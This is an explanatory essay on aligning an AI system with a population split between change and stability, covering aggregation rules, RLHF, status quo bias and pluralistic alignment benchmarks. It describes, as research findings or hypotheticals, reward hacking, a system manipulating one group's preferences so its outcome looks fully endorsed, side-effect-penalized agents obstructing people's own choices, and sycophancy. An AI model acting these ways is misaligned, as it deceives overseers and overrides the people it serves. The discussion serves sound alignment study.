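# How an AI system can represent a divided population: competing preferences in value alignment

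## An AI system acting for people who disagree

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act in accordance with the values or preferences of the people it serves. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the task into a technical part, working out how to build values or principles into a system so that it follows them reliably, and a normative part, deciding which values or principles those should be. Many definitions barely address the normative part. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, find that several prominent researchers use phrases such as "our" objectives or "human interests", which could refer to all of humanity, a representative group, or only whoever runs the system.

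The vagueness does little harm while everyone wants the same thing, but it matters once a system serves people who want opposite things. For example, one group may want to change the rules of a shared institution while another wants to keep them. Whatever the system does for the first group then works against the second, and better engineering alone does not remove the conflict.

### Principals, preferences and values

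In economics, a principal is a person who delegates a task, and an agent is the one who carries it out. In value alignment, the AI system is the agent, and a principal is any person or group on whose behalf it acts. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment only has meaning relative to particular principals, so one system can serve some of them well and others badly. His main example is predictive policing software, which uses past arrest records to direct patrols. Arrest records track police activity more closely than crime, so heavily policed districts produce more arrests, and the software sends even more patrols there. The residents of those districts have the least opportunity to correct this.

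A preference is a ranking of outcomes, as when a person prefers A to B. Attaching a number to each outcome can also record how strongly the person prefers it. A value is a standard of what is good or bad and of what people ought to promote. Gabriel adds that a system can in practice only follow people's beliefs about value, whether or not objective values exist.

People's preferences often differ from their values. A smoker may prefer a cigarette now and still believe that she ought to quit. Choices are evidence of what people value, but *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns against treating choices and values as interchangeable, because a choice made in one context does not reflect everything a person cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some values may have no common measure, and that putting them on a single numerical scale hides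 this. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by all the people concerned.

Alignment research mostly uses preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. By its count, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% named no specific group whose values should count. These figures are rough, because the sample grew out of four influential papers closely tied to learning from human feedback, so it probably over-represents preference methods. Pairs of readers also agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined values. Still, preferences are practical to use because a system can observe people's choices, while values are much harder to record.

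### One user, or everyone at once

A writing assistant serves one user at a time. If a supporter of reform asks it for a petition and an opponent asks for a speech against the petition, it can write both, and their disagreement doesn't make it less useful to either of them. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note that most technical work concentrates on this case of one person and one agent, and that alignment with a society also needs serious thought.

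When an AI system runs a public service, moderates a forum or allocates a budget, each decision applies to everyone. A city has one budget, and a deleted post disappears for the people who liked it as well as those who objected to it. Such a system needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into a single ranking or choice.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, give this a simple formal shape. They write the system as a function

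f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n people or groups with a stake in the answer, and Y is the output. For a fixed request, the system works like a voting rule whose candidates are all the possible outputs. Their illustration is a chatbot that helps school pupils to choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want scholarships and entry requirements, and eight institutions each want a prominent place for themselves. The pupil gets one answer, and it cannot give every institution the top place.

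An aggregation rule need not be fair. A function that always returns the favourite of the first person on the list is formally an aggregation rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, calls such a rule dictatorial. Bachmann and colleagues add that many current AI systems take no input from the people they affect, which one may regard as an even more extreme dictatorship.

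General-purpose chatbots fall between the two situations. Each conversation is private and can suit its user, but the developer sets the model's defaults for everyone, including how it handles contested political questions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A default that reaches so many people is somewhat like a collective decision, even if nobody made it as one.

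### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit describe this difference as one between direct and social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, while a socially aligned system pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and receive no compensation.

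Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds software to screen job applications and removes the variable for race to prevent racial bias. The software picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the software doesn't achieve Ted's own goal. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users on a social network, learns that it increases political polarisation, and carries on. His system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a variant, the polarisation dismays Mark, and the same software is also a failure of direct alignment because he described his own goals too narrowly.

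Social alignment would reduce to direct alignment if society had a complete ranking of all the choices the system could face, and if society itself built and controlled the system. Korinek and Balwit treat this as a benchmark that no real society reaches. People disagree, and results going back to Condorcet and Arrow rule out any general method of combining individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking without making one person a dictator.

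People who disagree may still share a partial ordering. Everyone may agree that A is better than both B and C, while nobody can establish a common ranking of B and C. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices respect the part of the ordering on which society agrees. That part grows if near-universal agreement is enough and unanimity isn't required. Their examples are saving lives and refraining from active discrimination against minorities, which a small fraction of people might still reject. Larger groups generally agree on less than smaller and more homogeneous ones, so the ordering has more gaps for a nation than for a club.

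Where the partial ordering of social preferences has gaps, it doesn't determine what the system should do. Sometimes this is harmless, because people agree that operators should be free to choose for themselves, as when two companies compete for customers within the law. In other cases people want the matter settled but disagree about how, so any choice will be contentious. Korinek and Balwit leave these cases to governance, which has to establish a social preference where none exists. Because no choice on a contested question contradicts the partial ordering, a system could give one side everything it wants and still count as socially aligned under their definition.

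### What people disagree about

How far a conflict can be resolved depends on whether it comes from differences of taste, interest, factual belief or value. Members of an online forum who argue about its rules, for example, may differ in any of these ways.

Some members want the newest posts at the top and others want the most popular. This is a difference of taste, and the forum can let each member choose a display. A ban on advertising creates a conflict of interests, because it harms the members who trade there and benefits those who do not. The conflict remains even if both sides agree on every fact, but a payment or a concession may settle it. Members may also disagree about whether a real-name policy would reduce abuse. That is a question of fact, and a trial period could change minds on both sides. Some members also hold that people should be free to mock a religion, while others hold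 that nobody should have to put up with it. Evidence and compensation may narrow this conflict of values, but they do not decide it. Gabriel explains this by the philosophical distinction between facts and values, which implies that a record of what people do or believe, however large, cannot by itself establish what they ought to do.

Real disputes mix all four, and a simple vote or click does not reveal the mixture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) therefore objects to treating all human feedback uniformly, because doing so counts a surface preference in the same way as a deep moral commitment. Preferences about rules raise a further difficulty because they usually concern how other people should behave. Gabriel argues that a system that counts such preferences automatically, with no further standard to judge them by, can restrict those people's freedom.

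### How preferences enter a model

The best-known method for putting human preferences into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. A language model first learns to continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large model with only this training a phrase about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then runs on into unrelated fragments of web text. Developers therefore train the model on example answers before applying RLHF, which in outline has four steps.

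1. People compare responses. They see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. It is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how well people will like the response. In the usual version, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.
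3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.
4. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. Training maximises the reward minus β times the drift, where β is a number that the developers choose and the drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version.

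The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained hard to score well will exploit the reward model's errors. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) says the penalty is meant to prevent this exploitation, known as reward hacking, and to preserve the model's language ability. The model from which drift is measured varies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, measured it from a model already trained on example answers rather than from the raw base model.

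RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it alongside training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. A question such as whether a community should change its rules has no checkable answer, so models still depend on preference data or principles someone has written for such questions.

The second step, fitting the reward model, matters most for a divided population. The standard reward model gives each response one score for all readers, and fitting that score to the pooled comparisons of people who disagree amounts to a hidden voting rule. The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. Smart and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper's frank acknowledgement that its procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers,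 and not to broader human values.

### The running example

In this invented case, a community of 100 people lives under one set of rules, and an AI system that acts for all of them must choose one of three options: full reform (R), a gradual and reversible reform (G), or the present rules (S). The change group wants to alter the rules, and the stability group wants to keep them. Each figure is the value, from 0 to 10, that every member of a group places on an option.

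| Group | Members | Full reform (R) | Gradual, reversible reform (G) | Present rules (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change group | 55 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability group | 45 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

S is also the status quo, which continues if nobody makes a decision. The example simplifies by assuming that all members of a group think alike, that everyone reports honestly, and that a 6 from one person means as much as a 6 from another. Economists have long disputed the last assumption. The numbers also don't show whether a preference comes from taste, interest, factual belief or values.

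Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering cannot rank the three options here. The 55 rank R above G and G above S, and the 45 rank them in the reverse order, so the community is split on every pair. Relaxing unanimity to a two-thirds majority does not change this, since neither group is that large. If there were a fourth option that all 100 people rated below G, the ordering would place G above it.

Anyone who builds or oversees such a system faces three questions. How should it represent the two groups when a single average score describes neither? What rule should it use to choose one option for all 100? And how can it avoid steering the community, that is, using its own influence to push them toward one outcome?

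The third question arises because the figures in the table can change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through dealing with a system, so a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has changed what they want. Suppose the system talked all 45 members of the stability group into valuing the options exactly as the change group does. It could then choose R, everyone would report a 10, and by that measure the system would be perfectly aligned with the whole community.

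## Why change against stability is a special kind of disagreement

In the community of 100, the change group and the stability group disagree about rules that are already in force. Only the change group loses by waiting, because the stability group already has what it wants. By contrast, if two groups of neighbours cannot agree whether an empty plot should become a playground or a garden, both lose by waiting, because the plot stays empty until they settle the matter.

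### What divides the two groups

Whether a person favors change or stability depends on which rule is in question and when. Someone can want to keep the voting rules but change the membership fee. If full reform (R) passes, the people who fought for it become its defenders, and anyone who wants the old rules (S) back is now asking for change.

Two alignment researchers with conservative views have proposed that political labels are based on this division. By their definition, conservatives generally want to keep social rules as they are and liberals want to change them, whatever the rules are about. They say this explains why opponents of immigration tend to side with opponents of sex education, although the two issues have little in common. In their view, a liberal treats a rule as suspect until someone justifies it, while a conservative treats it as legitimate until someone shows that it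 does harm.

Some readers objected that the proposal misdescribes both sides. One called its picture of liberalism and conservatism oversimplified and inaccurate. Another said that conservatives want to return to an idealised past, not keep things as they are. One of the two researchers replied that theirs was a conservative vision and not the only one. The definition does fail to match the labels in clear cases. A person who wants to restore a rule that parliament abolished forty years ago wants change, and a liberal who defends an existing constitutional right wants stability. But the division between people who want change and people who want stability is real, whether or not it matches those labels.

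"Keeping things as they are" is ambiguous too. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) distinguishes the present level of something from whatever results if nobody intervenes. The two are the same as long as circumstances don't change. If the community grew from 100 members to 10,000, a rule that everyone meets in one room would still be in force, but the meetings would no longer work as before. Some of the stability group might then ask for a new rule to keep the old way of life. In the running example nothing else is changing, so S is the status quo in both senses.

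### Four things people may want

The stability group's 10 for S may reflect different wishes. Some members may think that the present rules give better results than R would. Others may accept R but want to adopt it over ten years instead of one. A few may accept the result of any fair vote and object only when an AI system makes the choice. Some may want to keep the present rules because they exist and people care about them, even if a better set is available. Members of the change group may also care mainly about the outcome, the speed or the procedure. Those who care about procedure may, for instance, object that nobody consulted them about the present rules.

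Different offers would satisfy these people. Evidence that R works well elsewhere may persuade those who care about results, a longer timetable may satisfy those who care about pace, and a binding vote may satisfy those who care about procedure. None of these offers helps someone who wants a valued thing to survive.

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this last wish a well-known defence in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which argues for a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. People can value a particular thing for itself, not just for the amount of value in it, and they can also value it because of its special relation to them. Cohen adds more briefly that people must accept some things as given. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, cites Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly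 better one. In Cohen's view, that person has treated the statue as a mere container of beauty. Harry's post *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), on the blog Crooked Timber, noted that Cohen declined to say how much weight this reason for keeping things should carry against other reasons.

Nebel doubts that a thing's existence alone gives us reason to preserve it. Nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, for example. Cohen gave All Souls, an Oxford college, as an example of something worth preserving. If the college became a Christian rock label and could still change back, his principle would give some reason to keep the label and none to restore the college. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that many of Cohen's cases need no special principle, because people who judge acts by their outcomes can count a thing's historical significance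 as part of its value.

Preferences of Cohen's kind are difficult for an AI system to work with in practice because they depend on which rules are in force. If the community had lived under R for thirty years, the stability group might no longer give S a 10, since what its members wanted to preserve would be gone, and some of them might have grown attached to R. The scores in the running example describe a community that lives under S, so a system would have to collect new scores after any change.

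### The default decides who can refuse

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side gets if the sides reach no agreement. A side has no reason to accept anything worse than that. The table below applies this to the running example.

| What happens without an agreement | Change group gets | Stability group gets | Option that both prefer to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules (S) | 0 | 10 | None |
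| Full reform (R) | 10 | 0 | None |
| Gradual reform (G) | 6 | 5 | None |
| The rules expire, leaving a muddle worth 2 to everyone | 2 | 2 | G |

When S is the default, the stability group already has its 10, so it refuses both G, which would give it 5, and R, which would give it 0. If R is the default instead, the change group has its 10 and refuses the alternatives. Bargaining therefore leaves S in place in one community and R in the other, although the two communities have identical people and scores. A lottery between the options would not help, because any chance of losing S is worse for the stability group than keeping it for certain. Nash bargaining, a standard rule for sharing the gains from an agreement, also returns the default because there are no gains to share.

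The last row adds an invented default that neither side likes. Both groups now gain from G, while R and S are each unacceptable to the group that would get 0. So the stability group's power to refuse comes from the default, not from its size or the strength of its feelings.

An AI system that waits for both groups to agree before acting therefore favors the stability group, which gets 10 while the change group gets 0 for as long as the talks last. Introducing R first and inviting objections afterwards would give the change group the same advantage.

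### How many votes a change needs

Voting removes the veto, but a high threshold can restore most of it. The change group has 55 votes, so R passes under a simple majority rule, which requires 51. Any threshold of 56 or more keeps S in place, including a two-thirds rule, which requires 67.

The classic argument for simple majority is a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. He showed that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie; it treats all voters alike; it treats both options alike; and if an option is tied or ahead, one more vote in its favour makes it win. A two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options alike, since 45 votes out of 100 are enough to keep the present rules but 55 are too few to replace them. May's theorem does not prove that the options deserve equal treatment, and anyone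 who shares Cohen's bias towards existing things would reject that condition.

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor also arrived at majority rule in 1969, by asking how often a voter can expect to get her way. Take three voters who each support or oppose a proposal with equal probability, independently of one another. Under majority rule, a voter loses only if both of the others disagree with her, which happens one time in four, so she gets her way 75% of the time. If change instead needs all three votes, a voter who wants to keep the rules always wins, but one who wants change wins only one time in four, so a voter gets her way 62.5% of the time on average. This result assumes that losing is equally bad on either side. If a mistaken reform does far more damage than a missed one, a higher threshold may be better.

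James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the case for higher thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that every voting rule has two kinds of costs. External costs are the harms a decision imposes on people against their will. These shrink as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone can block the decision. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they grow with the threshold. The best threshold minimizes the total of these costs, and it may be close to unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm some people.

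This accounting leaves out the people whom inaction harms. In the running example, 55 members live under rules they value at 0, and a unanimity rule would let any one of the other 45 keep those rules in place. A high threshold also doesn't protect the stability group permanently. If R ever came into force, a two-thirds rule would block every attempt to bring S back.

### The ratchet argument

The two researchers who proposed the definition above also argue that defenders of existing rules are bound to lose over time. Change would then work like a ratchet, a mechanism that turns in only one direction. This argument does not depend on their further claim that conflict is valuable in itself. It has four premises.

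1. People challenge rules one at a time, and a single rule is hard to defend apart from the others around it.
2. Challengers can keep asking. A hundred refusals leave the question open, but one concession settles it.
3. Each concession sets a precedent that makes the next one easier to win.
4. Taking back a concession costs much more than granting it.

Restrictive rules therefore disappear one after another, and their defenders can choose only how long each one lasts. The researchers use a family as their model. A child who isn't allowed to stay up late on school nights asks about weekends, then about holidays, and the parents don't have a separate reason ready for each case. Once most ten-year-olds have smartphones, a parent who refuses one looks unreasonable.

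The fourth premise is the weakest. Many governments have banned smoking in offices and on aircraft, and most of those bans have lasted, so new restrictions can be as hard to reverse as new freedoms. France banned mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, a change that no parent could have made alone. The ratchet is probably strongest where people decide separately and each follows the others. A community that decides together can also weaken the first two premises, by voting on rules as a package and by barring rejected proposals from being reintroduced for some years.

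One reader of the argument suggested instead that old norms fall because people who don't adapt lose out economically to those who do. If that is right, refusing concessions will not save the norms. The argument also needs a further premise to count against change, because a change can set precedents and be hard to reverse without being bad. The abolition of slavery is an example that few people regret.

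People who believe in the ratchet can still turn against a compromise. The stability group gives G a 5 because it is reversible. If its members come to think that G has a 60% chance of sliding into R, G's expected value to them falls to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2. At the same probability, its expected value to the change group rises to 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4. Anyone who proposes G as a compromise therefore has to show that the community can reverse it.

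### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton reasoned that somebody built the fence for a purpose, that the purpose may still matter, and that a newcomer may not see it. Removing the fence without knowing its purpose could let in whatever it kept out.

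Each step has exceptions. Some rules arose from habit or accident and never had a purpose. Others had a purpose that no longer applies, or a bad one, such as keeping certain people out. Sometimes no record of the purpose survives, and a strict demand for an explanation would then preserve the rule forever. A more modest version of the principle requires an inquiry before a reform but gives nobody a veto. It delays R only until the change group can explain why S exists.

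In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen extends a similar thought from rules to instincts. He suggests that people's reluctance to depart from the familiar probably has some lasting adaptive value, even when they can't give reasons for it. That is possible, but Bostrom and Ord show why this general value can't settle a particular case. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now makes many people ill.

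### The reversal test

Chesterton puts the burden of proof on reformers, but Bostrom and Ord shift it to defenders of the status quo who would reject a move in either direction. They start from evidence that people favour an option because it is the status quo. In a survey of California electricity customers, one group had reliable service and another had frequent interruptions at lower prices. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the reliable group, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the unreliable group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

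The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. Suppose the community must give 30 days' notice of any meeting, and the stability group opposes a cut to 20. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether its members would prefer 40. If they reject that too, they are claiming that 30 is better than any nearby number. Few values can be best in this sense, and it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them, so the members should explain why it is. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

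There can be good reasons to prefer the status quo. The metric system may be better than American units and still not be worth the cost of switching. A change may also be too risky if its possible losses outweigh its possible gains. To check whether such reasons are as strong as people think, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a safe, permanent treatment exactly makes up for the damage. Most people would approve of the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord argue that the treatment would therefore have been good even without the poison. Worries about risk and the difficulty of adjusting apply to the later rise in intelligence too,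 so people have already weighed them when they decline to stop it.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, replies that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. For example, in 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with one that did better in blind tastings, and customers objected because they did not want to lose the original. If people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, and only while they exist, that would explain why someone opposes change in both directions. Whether this answers the test depends on whether Cohen was right that people have such a reason. Critics of status quo bias would generally not accept long existence or money already spent as explanations.

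The test is more limited for disputes about social rules than the notice period example suggests. Many rules, such as one on whether to admit outsiders at all, have no opposite direction in which to change. Bostrom and Ord say that the verdict is less clear for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. The test therefore counts more strongly against people who refuse a small step like G than against those who refuse R. It also examines only judgements about consequences, so it doesn't address a member's objection to how the decision was made.

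### The present state as evidence of what people want

Machine learning researchers face a question close to Chesterton's. Instructions to a robot usually leave out most of what people care about, because nobody thinks to mention it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) propose that a robot can infer some of these unstated preferences from the state of the room it starts in. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, so she was probably taking care not to break it.

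Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers many possible descriptions of what Alice wants. For each description θ it works out how likely she was to leave the room in its present state, s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(path | θ) over all past paths that end in s₀

The algorithm assumes that Alice usually takes the better action when it is much better than the alternatives, and acts almost at random when the difference is small. It picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely, adjusted for how plausible each θ was beforehand. It then adds the inferred reward to a weighted version of the robot's explicit instructions.

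In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It also learned to pick apples without being told to, because Alice had left two in a basket. It failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an unbroken vase she never came near was no evidence that she cared about it.

The method's design favours stability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the starting state will very probably have the highest inferred reward, and that this reward will usually conflict with instructions that call for change. The robot can still infer that an activity was under way and continue it, as in the apples example. But the longer something has been left undisturbed, like the unbroken vase, the more strongly the algorithm infers that Alice cares about it.

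A divided community is a harder case than Alice's room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as a choice that a person made from all the possible states. Alice could have broken the vase, but a majority that lacks the votes for reform could not have chosen R. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that most members prefer S and that most prefer R. If the rules are easy to change, S might survive with probability 0.9 when most members prefer it and 0.1 when they do not. Finding S in force then makes the observer 90% confident that most members prefer it. If every change needs 67 votes and neither side has ever had that many, S survives either way, so its survival is not evidence of what most members prefer.

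An algorithm that ignored the voting rule would infer from a blocked reform that people were content with the status quo. Shah and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating the environment as the product of several people with different goals. That would help with the divided community, but the algorithm would also need to know how much power each person had.

### The present state as a baseline

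Other researchers skip the inference and simply charge the system for disturbing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such a system's total reward as

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β again sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

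If the baseline is the state in which the system started, the system also loses reward when other people make irreversible changes. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, although this did nothing for its own task. In the community of 100, such a system would have an incentive to obstruct the members' own vote for a lasting reform.

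The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the system had done nothing from the start. The system is then not penalized for the members' vote, but it can gain by undoing its own work. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A system that carried out a reform at the members' request could likewise gain by undoing it later. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the system is penalized for each effect only once.

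Even this version penalizes the system only for what it does. The system could keep S running for a century without any penalty, and only the task reward could reflect the harm to the 55 members who value S at 0. Shah and colleagues found a small case of this when they compared two side-effect penalties with RLSP. A toy train needed a fresh battery, but the robot's instructions did not mention the train. Both penalties counted changing the battery as a disturbance, and the train stopped.

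The size of the penalty on a reform also depends on how deviation is measured. Krakovna and colleagues measure it as the average loss in how easily the system can reach other states. A change receives a small penalty if everything that was possible before is still possible afterwards, so a truly reversible G would be penalized much less than an R that nobody could undo.

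## What it can mean to represent several groups

Suppose a member of the community of 100 asks a chatbot, "Should we adopt the full reform?" The chatbot could set out the case for each option, or argue for whichever side she asks it to take. It could also recommend full reform (R) in some conversations and the present rules (S) in others, in proportion to how many people favour each. Each approach represents both groups in some sense. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) treats them as three kinds of pluralistic alignment, which aims to reflect differing human values instead of one averaged preference.

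### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers to it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all of these answers, either as a list or in one combined response. If asked about the reform, it would explain why some members want R, why others want S, and what the gradual reform (G) would involve. Nobody ranks G first, but all 100 members score it at 5 or more, so it would probably count as reasonable.

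Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully reflects a requested perspective, such as a value, a school of thought or a group's outlook. The model gives the case for S to a member who asks for the stability group's view and the case for R to one who asks for the change group's view.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If people asked it 100 times which option is best, its answer would be R about 55 times, S about 45 times, and never G, because G is nobody's favourite.

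### Who decides which views are reasonable

Suppose three of the 100 members want to abolish the rules. The definition of a reasonable answer sets no threshold, so someone has to decide whether three people are enough. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that panels of experts could make such decisions only for a limited number of questions, and that a badly drawn window creates false balance by presenting weak positions as equal to strong ones. They suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has. When asked about the reform, the chatbot could easily do this by saying that three members want abolition.

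The window also affects the dispute between change and stability. A reform few people have heard of has little support yet, so it can enter the window only through evidence, which somebody must look for and judge. A system that went by popularity alone would leave out most new proposals and so favour the rules people already know.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, pairs two measures because a longer list of views is not always better. Coverage is the share of people's views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. If the window contains R, G and S, an answer that presents R, S and an invented compromise scores two thirds on both. Adding ten more invented views would leave coverage at two thirds but cut validity to 2 in 13.

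In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) object to bare lists of views because they don't show where the views come from. In a hospital, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate disagree partly because they have different duties. Ratto and colleagues would have a model link each view to the role it comes from. That would help readers understand the disagreement, although someone would have to choose the roles.

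### How much of the range models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote down their views on three of 60 contested questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented each view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A group's view counted as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

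The eight models, all released by 2025, covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. Even the best answers from all eight together would have covered only 69%. When the researchers weighted each view by the number of people who held it, the average score was 0.48. Answers that covered only the most common view on each question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. Some of this shortfall may come from the method, because people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

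The unweighted score also depends on how finely researchers divide opinion. The stability group, for instance, has four reasons for resisting R: results, pace, procedure and attachment to what exists. An answer that explains R and one of these reasons covers both views if the stability group counts as one view, but only two of five if each reason counts as a separate view.

The range of views a model presents also depends on what the user reveals. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the separate claims that people made in real discussions. Models covered fewer of those claims when given the user's beliefs. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A member who mentions that she likes the present rules may therefore hear less of the case for R. Training can widen that range, and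 *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fairly small models can learn to present several viewpoints unprompted.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues studied only Americans. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, such as advice on coping with a loss. For each request, two responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a model's default. One of the value scales runs from tradition and religion to reason and social change, which is close to the division between the stability group and the change group.

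People's choices spread widely along this scale in every country, with most near the middle. But in English, nearly all the responses from the 21 language models the researchers tested fell on the side of reason, social change and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. Another model scored the responses and agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the lean is too consistent to be a scoring error.

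Zhang and colleagues also found that the models could express other values when asked. Only 15% of sets of four independently generated responses contained at least one traditional response. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by people in the five countries.

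### Taking any side on request

Steerable pluralism becomes difficult when the requested view is objectionable. Suppose a member asks the chatbot to argue that supporters of R should lose their votes. Agreeing would help attack the community's decision procedure, but refusing would leave a view unrepresented. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some views, such as hate speech, and they accept that choosing which ones to exclude is as subjective as choosing which answers are reasonable. The chatbot could also explain why some people hold the view without arguing for it.

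Existing models draw this line inconsistently. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models personas that favoured either government power or individual rights, then measured how far they endorsed actions that restrict rights. Gemma 3 27B followed the persona in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the persona in English but changed its answers much more in other languages. In a bilingual community, the same chatbot could therefore refuse a request in one language and grant it in the other.

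Models also differ in how easily they can be steered, and some values are harder to steer than others. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tried to steer models towards and away from 32 values at several strengths. Phi-4 and Claude-4 shifted little, especially when told to reject a value, while Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 shifted a lot. The models' expression of conformity hardly changed in either direction. Some members of the stability group probably care about conformity, and a model that cannot express more or less of it on request may represent them poorly.

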